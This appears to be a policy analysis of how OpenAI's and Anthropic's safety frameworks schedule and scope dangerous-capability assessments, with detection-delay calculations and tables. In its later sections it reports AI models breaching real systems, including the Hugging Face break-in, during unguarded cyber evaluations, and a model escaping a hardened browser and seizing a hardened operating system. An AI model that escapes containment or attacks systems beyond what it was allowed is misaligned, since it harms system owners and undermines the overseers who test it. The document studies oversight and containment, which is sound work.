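Some compute triggers remain. Naver, a South Korean internet company included in METR's comparison, aims to evaluate its systems quarterly, or sooner if their performance has increased sixfold, and it treats the amount of computing as an indicator of performance. The EU's code of practice also lists training compute among the possible triggers for lighter evaluations, but lets developers set the threshold.

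### OpenAI's reason for change

OpenAI's April 2025 revision dropped the twofold rule, and its sections on testing tie assessments to deployments rather than to any multiple of compute. Every model the framework covers must go through a set of automated evaluations before deployment. OpenAI will also assess a checkpoint during development, but only if its forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before external release. The revision also dropped the promise to test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change.

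OpenAI's change log lists 12 key changes but not the removal of the twofold rule, so a reader who relied on the log would not know that the rule had existed. The log does include at least one other reduction, which is giving less priority to safety drills.

According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), advances in reasoning let the company improve its models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs", so its evaluations have to keep up. OpenAI gave this as its reason for adding automated tests that it could run more often. It did not say that it dropped the twofold rule for the same reason, though that is the most natural explanation.

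The problem behind this argument is real. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at solving problems without improving its prediction of ordinary text, so a measure based on loss may barely change. Giving a finished model more time to think does not change its training compute. Either method could take a model across a threshold without making an assessment due under a twofold rule.

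But this is a reason to add another trigger, not to remove the existing one. A large pretraining run can still produce a dangerous model, and the twofold rule would still require assessments during it. The old text also called for evaluations after a major algorithmic breakthrough, and the advances in reasoning that OpenAI describes would seem to count as one.

Suppose OpenAI spends five months training a model that will have ten times the effective compute of the last one it assessed, and effective compute grows at a steady rate. Under the old rule, assessments come due after one, two and four months, when the model reaches 2x, 4x and 8x. If the model crosses a threshold after six weeks, the second assessment could detect this two weeks later. Under the new text, unless OpenAI's forecasts have led it to select a checkpoint, the first required assessment may come only after training ends,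 at least three and a half months after the crossing.

The revision adds much less risk of missing dangerous capabilities if OpenAI releases models often. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a developer that releases a model every two months increases it by a factor of only about 1.4 between releases. Assessing each release would then mean testing more often than the twofold rule required. The added risk is greatest during long training runs and for models that OpenAI keeps to itself, because there may be no release to prompt a test.

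The revision lowers the minimum testing required, because it replaces a fixed compute interval with OpenAI's own forecast of whether a model could be dangerous. If that forecast underestimates the danger, OpenAI may skip the assessment that would have corrected it. OpenAI may well test more than its framework requires, and the revision still allows it to assess a model at every doubling of compute.

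OpenAI could have kept the twofold rule for large training runs and added another, equally firm trigger. One option is inference compute, the computing a model uses when it runs, which the EU code names as a possible trigger and which would help catch gains from longer thinking. Another is a benchmark score. According to METR, Magic, an AI coding company, committed to adopting a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations once a model scored above 50% on a coding benchmark at the end of a training run. A score can capture gains from reinforcement learning that loss misses, although a developer would have to keep replacing the benchmark as its models mastered it.

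## Spacing assessments by time or by the developer's judgement

A calendar rule covers gains that a compute rule misses, because it requires regular evaluations whether a model improves through a larger training run, fine-tuning or better tools. Anthropic's first policy promised an evaluation after every fourfold jump in effective compute and also "every 3 months to monitor fine-tuning/tooling/etc improvements". About a year later, the company had missed the three-month deadline and doubled the interval to six months.

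### Three days late

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that its latest evaluations had finished three days after the three-month limit. The company said the extra days improved the evaluations by letting its teams refine their elicitation. It then clarified how to count the interval and extended it to six months "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation". Anthropic gives a broader reason in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), where it says that testing every three months had forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive tests and better methods.

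The overrun hardly affected detection. If every interval ran three days over, the mean delay in detecting a capability would rise by about 3%, whereas doubling the interval to six months would double the delay unless the tests improved. Anthropic could have prevented the breach with a week's grace period, so the case for six months depends on whether the extra time leads to better tests.

In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Stein-Perlman (2024), who compares AI companies' safety commitments, wrote that the new six-month interval "seems fine for now" but objected to the wording of the commitment. Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether six months had passed or compute had grown fourfold, and to run a comprehensive assessment if so. Stein-Perlman wanted Anthropic to commit plainly to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months.

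An Anthropic employee who had worked on the revision replied that this made no sense, because the policy already said so. Stein-Perlman disagreed, arguing that if "routinely" meant once every two months, Anthropic might check after five and a half months, find nothing due, and not check again until seven and a half. Another commenter thought this was a drafting accident and that Anthropic meant to start testing at six months. Stein-Perlman agreed that the company surely intended no more than six months, and objected mainly because loose wording makes it hard to tell what a company has committed to.

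The text does allow the longer gap. With checks every two months, the wait before a comprehensive assessment starts could approach eight months. If the checks fall at random relative to the deadline, the wait would average seven months.

The same commenter pointed out another way the schedule could slip. The old policy seemed to require each round of evaluations to finish within three months of the last, which is awkward when nobody knows how long a round will take. The commenter understood the new policy to set a deadline for starting a round instead. That is easier to comply with, but if each round took six weeks and the deadline were counted from the end of the last round, the cycle would stretch to seven and a half months.

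### How much better the tests would have to be

Suppose a rushed test every three months has a sensitivity of 0.6, and a careful test every six months has a sensitivity of 0.8. The mean delay before detection is T(1/s − 1/2), where T is the interval between tests and s is their sensitivity. This gives 3.5 months for the rushed tests and 4.5 months for the careful ones. The careful tests would need a sensitivity of about 0.92 to match the rushed tests' delay.

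These sensitivities are invented, but the formula gives the break-even point for any old sensitivity s. Doubling the interval leaves the mean delay unchanged when the new sensitivity is 4s/(2 + s).

| Sensitivity of the test every three months | Sensitivity needed every six months |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.52 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.92 |
| 0.67 | 1.00 |

If the old tests caught more than two-thirds of crossings, no improvement to the tests could make up for the longer interval between them. Anthropic's argument is therefore strongest if its old tests were poor. To defend the revision on mean delay alone, the company would have to accept that a round of its earlier testing would have missed at least a third of the models that had crossed a threshold.

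The calculation assumes that crossings are spread evenly over time, that misses are independent and that nothing else triggers an assessment. The last assumption probably makes the revision look worse than it was, because the revision kept the fourfold compute trigger, which could prompt an earlier assessment.

The assumption that misses are independent matters more, because repeating a test does not correct systematic misses. The next table keeps the sensitivity of a single assessment at 0.6 or 0.8 and varies how many of the misses are systematic.

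| Misses that are systematic | Schedule | Detected within 3 months | Within 6 months | Within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Every 3 months | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| None | Every 6 months | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Half | Every 3 months | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Half | Every 6 months | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| All | Every 3 months | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| All | Every 6 months | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

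Within three months of a crossing, the longer interval is worse in every case. Within six months, it does better if more than a quarter of the rushed test's misses are systematic. That condition is not hard to meet, since Anthropic admitted in the same review that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, and gaps like these produce systematic misses.

So Anthropic's argument may well be right over six months or a year, provided that its staff use the time to improve their methods. The revision lengthened the interval without guaranteeing that they would. Anthropic could also have kept a quick test every three months and added a thorough one every six. That would have caught at least as many crossings as either schedule in the table, but it would have used some of the staff time that the company wanted to free up.

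### How much a model can improve between assessments

The delay formula measures delay in months, but what a model can do by the time someone detects a crossing depends on how fast models are improving. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is one way to convert months into growth. A model's time horizon is the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. For example, a model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

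METR originally found that time horizons were doubling about every seven months. In August 2025, Greenblatt put the doubling time at around 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025). By November 2026 it was about 3.6 months, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

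| Pace of progress | Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend reported in March 2025 | 7 months | 1.3x | 1.8x |
| 2024 | 185 days | 1.4x | 2.0x |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 1.6x | 2.6x |
| Reported in November 2026 | 3.6 months | 1.8x | 3.2x |

At the latest pace, models improve as much in six months as they did in almost a year under the seven-month trend. A developer that keeps its testing interval at six months has therefore loosened its testing about as much as if it had doubled the interval and the pace of progress had stayed constant, but a screener has no edit to the interval to examine.

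Faster progress makes the longer interval more dangerous, but it also makes the shorter one harder to carry out. Assessments would now have to come just under seven weeks apart to allow no more growth than Anthropic's original three months did at the old pace. If a round takes six weeks, the teams would be testing almost continuously, so Anthropic's worry about rushed work is more serious now than in 2024.

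Stein-Perlman anticipated part of this in 2024, arguing that once models were closer to being dangerous and progress was faster, people should be uncomfortable if a developer relied on tests from the last six months instead of testing the final model before release. Stein-Perlman also acknowledged that testing the final model delays its release and gives companies a reason to rush.

The pace could also slow again. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and predicted that it would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending on compute. METR's November figure shows no such slowdown yet. If growth does slow, a fixed interval between assessments will allow less of it than now, again without any revision to the framework.

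These multiples are only a rough guide to danger. Time horizons are measured largely on software tasks, so doubling a model's time horizon does not necessarily make it twice as useful to someone making a biological weapon. Equal multiples also may not represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes differ little in how hard they are for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through the easier range before the recent speed-up, so this finding does not account for the speed-up. Each doubling may now represent a larger gain than some earlier ones.

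The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% error would put six months of growth between 2.9x and 3.6x. The true doubling time could still be different if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested.

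### Reports every three to six months

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) replaced the schedule for comprehensive assessments with one for publishing Risk Reports, which the company promised every three to six months. The current version keeps that timing. The change from "six months" in the 2024 policy to "three to six months" does not show that Anthropic tightened its schedule, because the 2024 interval governed tests rather than reports.

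A report has to include evidence about each model's capabilities, including evaluation results, but Anthropic sets no limit on how old those results may be, so it could publish in August based on tests from May. It could also test every week and publish twice a year, though it probably tests each major model around its release. How soon the company notices a crossing depends on its tests. The interval between reports limits how long the public waits for the company's account, though it may also prompt staff to run tests they would otherwise have put off.

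Version 3.4, in July 2026, let Risk Reports lag a little further behind model releases. Previously, a report covered all models publicly deployed when it was published. Now it covers those deployed as of a coverage date up to 30 days earlier. A model released the day after that date can be left out until the next report, which may come six months later, so the longest wait before a Risk Report has to cover a public model has risen from about six months to about seven. Anthropic gave a reason similar to its 2024 one. It wants the reports to be thorough, and finds this easier if staff do not have to incorporate very recent developments at short notice.

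The change slightly affects what the public learns, but it probably has almost no effect on whether Anthropic detects a crossing, because the company can test a model without including it in a report. The change would matter more if staff also began to treat the coverage date as the cut-off for their tests.

The company seems to have used most of the time allowed between reports. It published its first Risk Report in February 2026 and appears to have published the next in August. If so, the following one is due by February 2027. At the pace METR reported in November, time horizons roughly triple between reports about six months apart.

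### How the extra analyses changed

Between Risk Reports, Anthropic relies on "off-cycle updates", each an analysis of a single model's risks. Version 3.0 required one when the company publicly deployed a model that it determined was "significantly more capable" than any in the most recent Risk Report. It also required one within 30 days of the company determining that a model used only by its own staff belonged in the next report.

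Both triggers had changed by version 3.4. The changelog lists a refinement of the off-cycle updates under version 3.3, in May 2026, without giving a reason, and lists none under version 3.4. The most important difference, which the changelog's one-line description omits, is that Anthropic now compares a new model with every model whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed, whether in a Risk Report, a system card (the document it publishes with a new model) or elsewhere.

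Anthropic does not put a number on "significantly", but suppose it means 30% better on some scale. The last Risk Report covered a model that scored 100. In May, the company releases a model that scores 120 and discusses its risks in a system card. In July, it releases one that scores 140. The old wording requires an analysis of the July model because it is 40% better than the model in the Risk Report. The new wording does not, because the July model is only 17% better than the May model.

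The new wording sensibly avoids repeated analysis. Under the old wording, once one model was much more capable than those covered in the last Risk Report, every later model of similar ability needed its own analysis, even if Anthropic had just published a thorough one for a very similar model. Dropping that requirement loses little if the analysis in the system card was good. But a brief discussion seems to count as much as a careful one, and a series of modest improvements could then add up to a large one before another analysis is due. The next scheduled Risk Report limits how long this can continue.

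The list of risks is also ambiguous. Anthropic compares a new public model with models for which it has analysed risks from chemical and biological weapons, misalignment "or" automated research. Read literally, this means a model could enter the comparison group after an analysis of only one of these risks. A screener could ask Anthropic to confirm that, to compare models on a given risk, it must have analysed that risk in the earlier model.

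The trigger for internal models has narrowed in two ways. It now covers only risks from misalignment and automated research, whereas version 3.0 referred to all the capability thresholds, including those for weapons. The old trigger also applied to every model that belonged in a Risk Report, including any that Anthropic was using for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The next Risk Report must still cover such a model, but the new off-cycle trigger does not mention it, so it is less clear whether an analysis is required within 30 days.

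### Waiting for someone to notice

A missed off-cycle update is much harder for outsiders to spot than a late Risk Report. They would have to show that a model was significantly more capable and that the company should have realised it, and they may not know that an internal model exists.

The 30-day deadline for internal models has a similar weakness, because the 30 days begin when Anthropic determines that a model's risks are significantly greater, and the company sets itself no deadline for deciding this. If staff start using a model in March and Anthropic makes the determination in June, an analysis published in early July can still be on time.

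Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the review covers the policy's main procedural commitments rather than substantive outcomes. A reviewer could confirm that an analysis appeared within 30 days of a determination, but would probably not ask whether Anthropic should have made the determination sooner.

Anthropic's trigger shares a weakness with OpenAI's forecasts, since a company that underestimates a model may skip the assessment that would have corrected its estimate. Suppose staff recognise 80% of the models that need a full assessment, and the assessment detects 90% of the dangerous models it examines. The company would then detect 72% of the dangerous models. Repeating the full assessment won't help with the 20% that staff fail to recognise, because those models are never given one.

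Anthropic's handling of its threshold for automated AI research shows how hard the judgement can be. The threshold is met if AI replaces the company's research staff outright, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the pace it would otherwise have had, plausibly because of automation. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR saw the unredacted report and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97.

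In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

Meanwhile, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. On 26 October, it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had already occurred. On 6 November, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's published work that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors it had determined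 the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

If the crossing came by 15 July, almost four months passed before Anthropic declared it, slightly longer than METR's time horizons take to double. If it came later, the delay was shorter, and there may have been none, because Anthropic based its decision on a forecast. Either way, Anthropic has admitted that it recognised an earlier acceleration only after it had happened, which is direct evidence that a developer's judgement can lag.

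Zinner points out that by the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research behind it is already done. Allowing Anthropic to act on expectations reduces that lag, but makes the decision harder to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's best estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. With a range that wide, reasonable people can disagree for months about whether the pace of progress has doubled.

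The episode doesn't show that assessing on a fixed schedule works better than relying on the developer's judgement. The scheduled August report made Anthropic commit to a figure that METR could dispute, but it did not declare the threshold met. The November decision came between scheduled reports, and without it the public might have waited until February.

### The case for flexibility

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes flexibility as the fundamental design principle of version 3.0. There are good reasons for some of this flexibility. A calendar rule can require a full assessment of a model that has hardly changed, then leave a much stronger one unexamined for months because it arrived a week after the last round. A developer that uses its judgement can skip assessing the first model and test the second at once. It can also respond to a training method or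 result that nobody foresaw when drafting the policy.

Judgement is particularly useful when ability rises in jumps. Suppose assessments come every six months and detect every crossing, so the mean delay before detection is three months. If staff also recognise 70% of crossings within two weeks and order an immediate assessment, the mean delay drops to about 1.25 months. Relying only on equally accurate assessments every three months would require more routine assessments and give a longer mean delay of 1.5 months.

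But this works only because the six-month assessment catches the other 30% of crossings. If the developer drops it and relies on judgement alone, those crossings may go undetected. They are also likely to be the surprising ones, since staff are quickest to recognise the dangers they expect. Anthropic's current policy keeps a fixed maximum interval between Risk Reports, but not between tests.

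## Which models are assessed, and at what stage

If a developer tests fewer of its models or starts testing them later in development, it can miss dangerous capabilities it would previously have caught, even if the tests and the interval between them stay the same.

The formula for detecting animal disease included the share of farms under surveillance. For AI, the equivalent is the share of capability threshold crossings that happen in models the framework covers, which can be very different from the share of models it covers. Suppose a framework covers nine of a developer's ten models and each assessment has a sensitivity of 0.8. If every model were equally likely to cross a threshold first, the developer would detect 72% of first crossings. But the strongest model usually crosses first, and often only staff can use it. If the framework leaves that model out, the developer may detect nothing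 until it prepares a release.

### From the training run to later upgrades

METR found that frameworks typically call for evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment. "Deployment" can mean use by the developer's own staff or release to the public, and the two may be months apart.

Suppose a model crosses a threshold on 1 March, midway through training. Training ends on 1 May, staff start using the model on 1 June, and the public gets it on 1 September.

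| First assessment | Detection delay | What the developer does with the model before then |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-training checkpoint, 1 April | 1 month | Trains it for another month |
| Finished model, 1 May | 2 months | Completes its training |
| Just before staff use it, 1 June | 3 months | Prepares it for internal use |
| Just before public release, 1 September | 6 months | Lets staff use it for three months |

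A checkpoint assessment can add to a later test but can't replace it, because an unfinished model may do worse than the finished one. A model can cross a threshold after release if the developer connects it to a new tool or lets customers fine-tune it. None of the four assessments in the table would detect that.

How early a test needs to happen depends on the protection it is meant to trigger. A test shortly before release can be early enough for safeguards against misuse by outsiders. But at the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework also requires safeguards against the model's own misaligned actions before large-scale internal use. A test shortly before release is too late for those safeguards, and for the ones a Critical model needs during development. A screener can therefore compare when the first compulsory test happens with when the earliest protection that depends on it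 is needed.

### What a compulsory test before release protects

Assessing models before every release makes a longer interval between scheduled assessments much less risky, but only for the public launch. Suppose a model has already crossed a threshold when staff start using it, four months before its release. Each assessment has a sensitivity of 0.8, and misses are independent.

| Calendar interval | Detected in the first 2 months of staff use | Detected before release, calendar tests only | Detected before release, with a compulsory release test |
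|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 6 months | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.91 |

Doubling the interval lowers the chance of detection before launch by 32 percentage points without the release test, but by only six points with it. If all the misses are systematic, the release test alone finds everything the method can find, so the longer interval does not lower the chance of detection before launch.

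The release test doesn't help detect a crossing during the first two months of staff use, when doubling the assessment interval still halves the chance of detection. It also can't detect a crossing that happens after release. If a new tool takes a released model across a threshold, the first chance to detect this is the next calendar assessment, unless the developer treats the new tool as a reason to test again.

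Testing every model before release is a good way to check for dangerous capabilities at launch. A developer that cites this testing to defend a longer interval between assessments still has to explain how it will notice if a model crosses a capability threshold while only its staff have access, or because of an upgrade.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic define their scope

Version 2 of OpenAI's safety framework and version 3.4 of Anthropic's both cover some models that the public cannot use. OpenAI must test a covered model before deployment, while Anthropic must publish an analysis of the model's risks, usually in a Risk Report.

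| Stage | OpenAI: which models it must test | Anthropic: which models it must analyse publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A checkpoint, if forecasts and threat models justify it | None specified |
| Internal use | Agents that substantially raise the capability frontier | Models it has determined pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research |
| Public release | Every frontier model | Every public model, in the next Risk Report |
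| Later changes | Models whose new features, fine-tuning access or released weights make the old reports inapplicable, and updates with unexpectedly large gains | The same public models again, in the next Risk Report |

OpenAI's entries are examples of a broader rule, which covers any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold whose risks an existing Safeguards Report does not address. A Safeguards Report sets out the protections for a deployment and the evidence that they work. So once OpenAI has suitable protections for High capability in biology, a new model that can reach High but not Critical may not need a new assessment under this rule. Skipping the assessment loses little if the protections still fit, but someone has to judge that the model has no plausible chance of reaching Critical, and the assessment would have been the best evidence for that.

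Several phrases could let a developer decide that a model is out of scope. An internal agent must represent a "substantial increase in the capability frontier", but it is unclear whose frontier this is. If it is the whole industry's, an agent far stronger than anything OpenAI had used before could fall outside the example because a competitor already had one like it. The word "unexpectedly" creates another gap because, read literally, it excludes from that example an update that produced a large gain if OpenAI had expected the gain. The general rule might still cover such an update.

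OpenAI also says that if it distills, fine-tunes or compresses a model it judged to be below High, the new model will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. This is sensible for compression, which rarely makes a model more capable. Fine-tuning is riskier because people often do it to add an ability.

The most important words in Anthropic's wording are "we have determined", because an internal model stays out of the Risk Report if nobody has examined it closely enough to decide how risky it is.

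The risks that can bring an internal model into scope do not include chemical and biological weapons. This is defensible because a small group of known employees is much less likely to misuse a model than the general public. But outsiders could steal the model, and in its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic treats theft of a model's weights as a way for attackers to gain weapons capabilities. If Anthropic has not noticed such a capability, it may be guarding the weights less carefully than it should.

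Anthropic promises to discuss in each Risk Report any decisions to start using in-scope models internally that would otherwise escape review because they fell between reports, and whether those decisions still seem reasonable. This may discourage careless decisions, but the discussion can come months after staff begin using the model.

Both companies name someone to settle unclear cases. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, has the final say on coverage, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer interprets its policy. A screener could ask either company which models it ruled out of scope and why, which would be much more informative than the wording alone.

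OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework covers internal models more narrowly. Its risk assessment process applies to models OpenAI has deployed externally, and "in some cases internally" for risks that come from circumventing oversight. A screener who read only this framework could underestimate how much testing of internal models OpenAI promises.

### The dispute over GPT-4.1

In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the document in which it usually reports safety tests. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get one because it was not a frontier model. Critics objected that the model's improvements over earlier models, especially at coding, made a safety report more important.

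The argument was about publication, and it does not show that OpenAI skipped the tests. But neither the duty to test nor the promise to publish clearly applies to a model that is not a frontier model. Version 2, dated the day after GPT-4.1's release, requires tests for "every frontier model" released externally and gives o1 and o3 as examples. When OpenAI announced Version 2, it said it would continue to publish its findings "with each frontier model release".

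OpenAI's position is easy to defend if it had already tested a model that was stronger in every relevant way, because a weaker model is then very unlikely to be the first to cross a threshold. It is harder to defend if the new model is weaker overall but better at something that matters for one of the threats. OpenAI could settle a dispute like this by publishing a short comparison with the last fully tested model in each risk area, which would take far less work than a full assessment.

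### When the test itself comes too late

Two episodes at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 exposed weaknesses in relying on pre-deployment tests. The milder one involved an internal model built to work on tasks for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use revealed failures that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and later restored limited access with better monitoring.

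These incidents show that internal use can reveal problems that earlier tests missed. They were failures of behaviour, so they aren't evidence that OpenAI's tests had missed a capability threshold. OpenAI could respond because only a limited group had access and the company was watching what the model did. If it had gone straight to a wide release, far more people would have been using the model when the problems were discovered.

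The Hugging Face break-in was more serious, and it happened during an assessment. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing the cyber capabilities of two models without the guardrails that might normally limit their ability to attack. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's strongest public model, and a stronger unreleased model. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined events from 26 June to 13 July in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July.

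OpenAI removed the guardrails because refusals can make a capable model appear harmless. Its framework therefore calls for testing a version that almost never refuses. But the developer is then running a model of uncertain ability with fewer protections than its customers' version has. OpenAI later said that, based on retrospective testing, its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident.

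So a developer cannot use an assessment's results to decide how securely to run that same assessment. It needs either an earlier estimate of what the model can do, made with less work, or strict containment by default. Not For Private Gain (2026), which examines OpenAI's compliance with its restructuring agreements, lists decisions that OpenAI's employees had to make about the incident, including how to test "an unreleased model of unknown capability" and whether to supervise it.

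According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest. It did not monitor every training and inference run that used tools, and a better monitor would not have helped with the runs left out.

After the disclosure, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models, like OpenAI's, had breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. More frequent assessment could therefore add some risk unless developers first contain the models they test.

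### How OpenAI came to judge Astra Critical

OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra's cyber capabilities in stages, while the model was in development. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold |
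| 28 August | Restarted the large reinforcement learning run under new requirements |
| 1 September | Announced that Astra met the Critical threshold |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached its conclusion the night before, from evaluations "over the past few days" and expert assessments. It then extended monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent, including during training and evaluation. If it had waited for the firm verdict of 1 September, these protections would have started 25 days later.

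OpenAI used those weeks to gather stronger evidence. Astra scored 100% on a public test of developing exploits from known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 newer flaws. During that test, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

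This sequence is good evidence for testing during development. If OpenAI had run its first assessment in the last week of August, just before release, Astra would have spent about three more weeks under the old protections. This estimate is rough because the August findings delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and without those delays the final tests might have come sooner.

Even so, Astra may have crossed the threshold some time before the August tests. OpenAI noticed the crossing before the public launch, but the new monitoring and security rules came only after some of Astra's development had taken place.

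### Evidence before training continues

OpenAI has since proposed moving some of the checks to the start of training. On 18 August, it said it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. On 28 September, it wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI described its proposals as initial guidelines and said it aspired to make this documentation a full safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence about a system's risks, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power.

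According to 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a training run's team writes the safety case before the run starts or continues, and someone from another team writes a dissent that looks for flaws in it. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if staff do not acknowledge a priority alert within a set time. 卜 presents all of this as required, whereas OpenAI says it "should be required", but 卜 also reports that OpenAI was already putting the recommendations into practice.

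A review before each run would come earlier than any test tied to deployment. It would also cover a model that OpenAI never planned to release, as long as the company trained it in a frontier reinforcement learning run. But the three technical parts listed for the safety case are alignment training, containment and monitoring, none of which tests whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. A team could write a persuasive case that its sandbox is secure while relying on an outdated estimate of the model's ability to escape. If OpenAI writes these guidelines into its next framework, a screener should check whether the framework requires each safety case to include recent capability results.

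OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, assigns containment to the research stage, alignment testing and close monitoring to internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale to external deployment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that OpenAI trains models in environments with no internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds.

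These measures make late detection less harmful by limiting what a model can do before anyone recognises it as dangerous, but they do much less to make detection earlier. If a developer replaced its checkpoint assessments with stronger containment, training might well become safer, but a dangerous capability would be more likely to go unnoticed until staff were using the model.

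## How much effort goes into drawing out a model's full ability

A developer can test the right model at the right time and still get a score that is too low, because the score depends on how hard the testers tried as well as on what the model can do. Drawing out a model's full ability takes money and staff time, and frameworks rarely specify how much of either a developer must spend. A revision can therefore lower the required effort by changing a few words, without changing the assessment schedule.

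### The ingredients

| Ingredient | What it adds |
|---|---|
| A version that does not refuse | Shows what the model could do for someone who has got round its safety training |
| Prompting | Gives the model clear instructions, worked examples or a request to reason step by step |
| Tools and scaffolding | Let the model run code, search and keep notes, with software that passes the results back to it |
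| Repeated attempts | Catch successes that come only some of the time |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on similar tasks |
| Token budget | Lets the model work for longer (tokens are the fragments of text it reads and writes) |
| Expert time | Lets a specialist see why an attempt failed and change the set-up |
| Calendar time | Leaves room for everything else before a decision is due |

Extra effort on one part of testing often cannot make up for neglecting another. A model that refuses to write an exploit will score zero whether it has one million tokens or 50 million, and a model without the means to run code cannot test whether its exploit works. So testers who handle seven parts thoroughly but neglect the eighth may still report that a dangerous model is harmless.

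Repeating a test doesn't make up for limits that keep the model from showing its full ability. Suppose a task takes ten million tokens, and the test stops each attempt at two million. Five attempts use as many tokens as one complete attempt, but all five fail, and so would 500. Running the whole assessment again next month would give the same result, because the same limit would stop every attempt too early.

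*Cyber-Zero* (2025) measured how much fine-tuning and repeated attempts each improved a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on hacking challenges. Before fine-tuning, the model solved 2.0% of the challenges on the first attempt and 3.0% within two. Afterwards, it solved 7.7% on the first attempt and 9.6% within two. Fine-tuning therefore almost quadrupled the first-attempt score. The second attempt added less than two percentage points, because a model that fails a challenge once will usually fail it again. If every challenge had been equally hard, a second attempt would have raised the fine-tuned model's score from 7.7% to 14.8%. The gain from fine-tuning would probably be smaller for a frontier model, whose developer may already have trained it on many similar problems.

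### Converting a missing technique into training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, expressed gains like these in a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is how much extra training compute would have improved performance by the same amount. They reviewed published techniques for improving a finished model, without running their own experiments, and estimated this figure for each one. They sorted the techniques into five types: tool use, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several answers, and generating training data.

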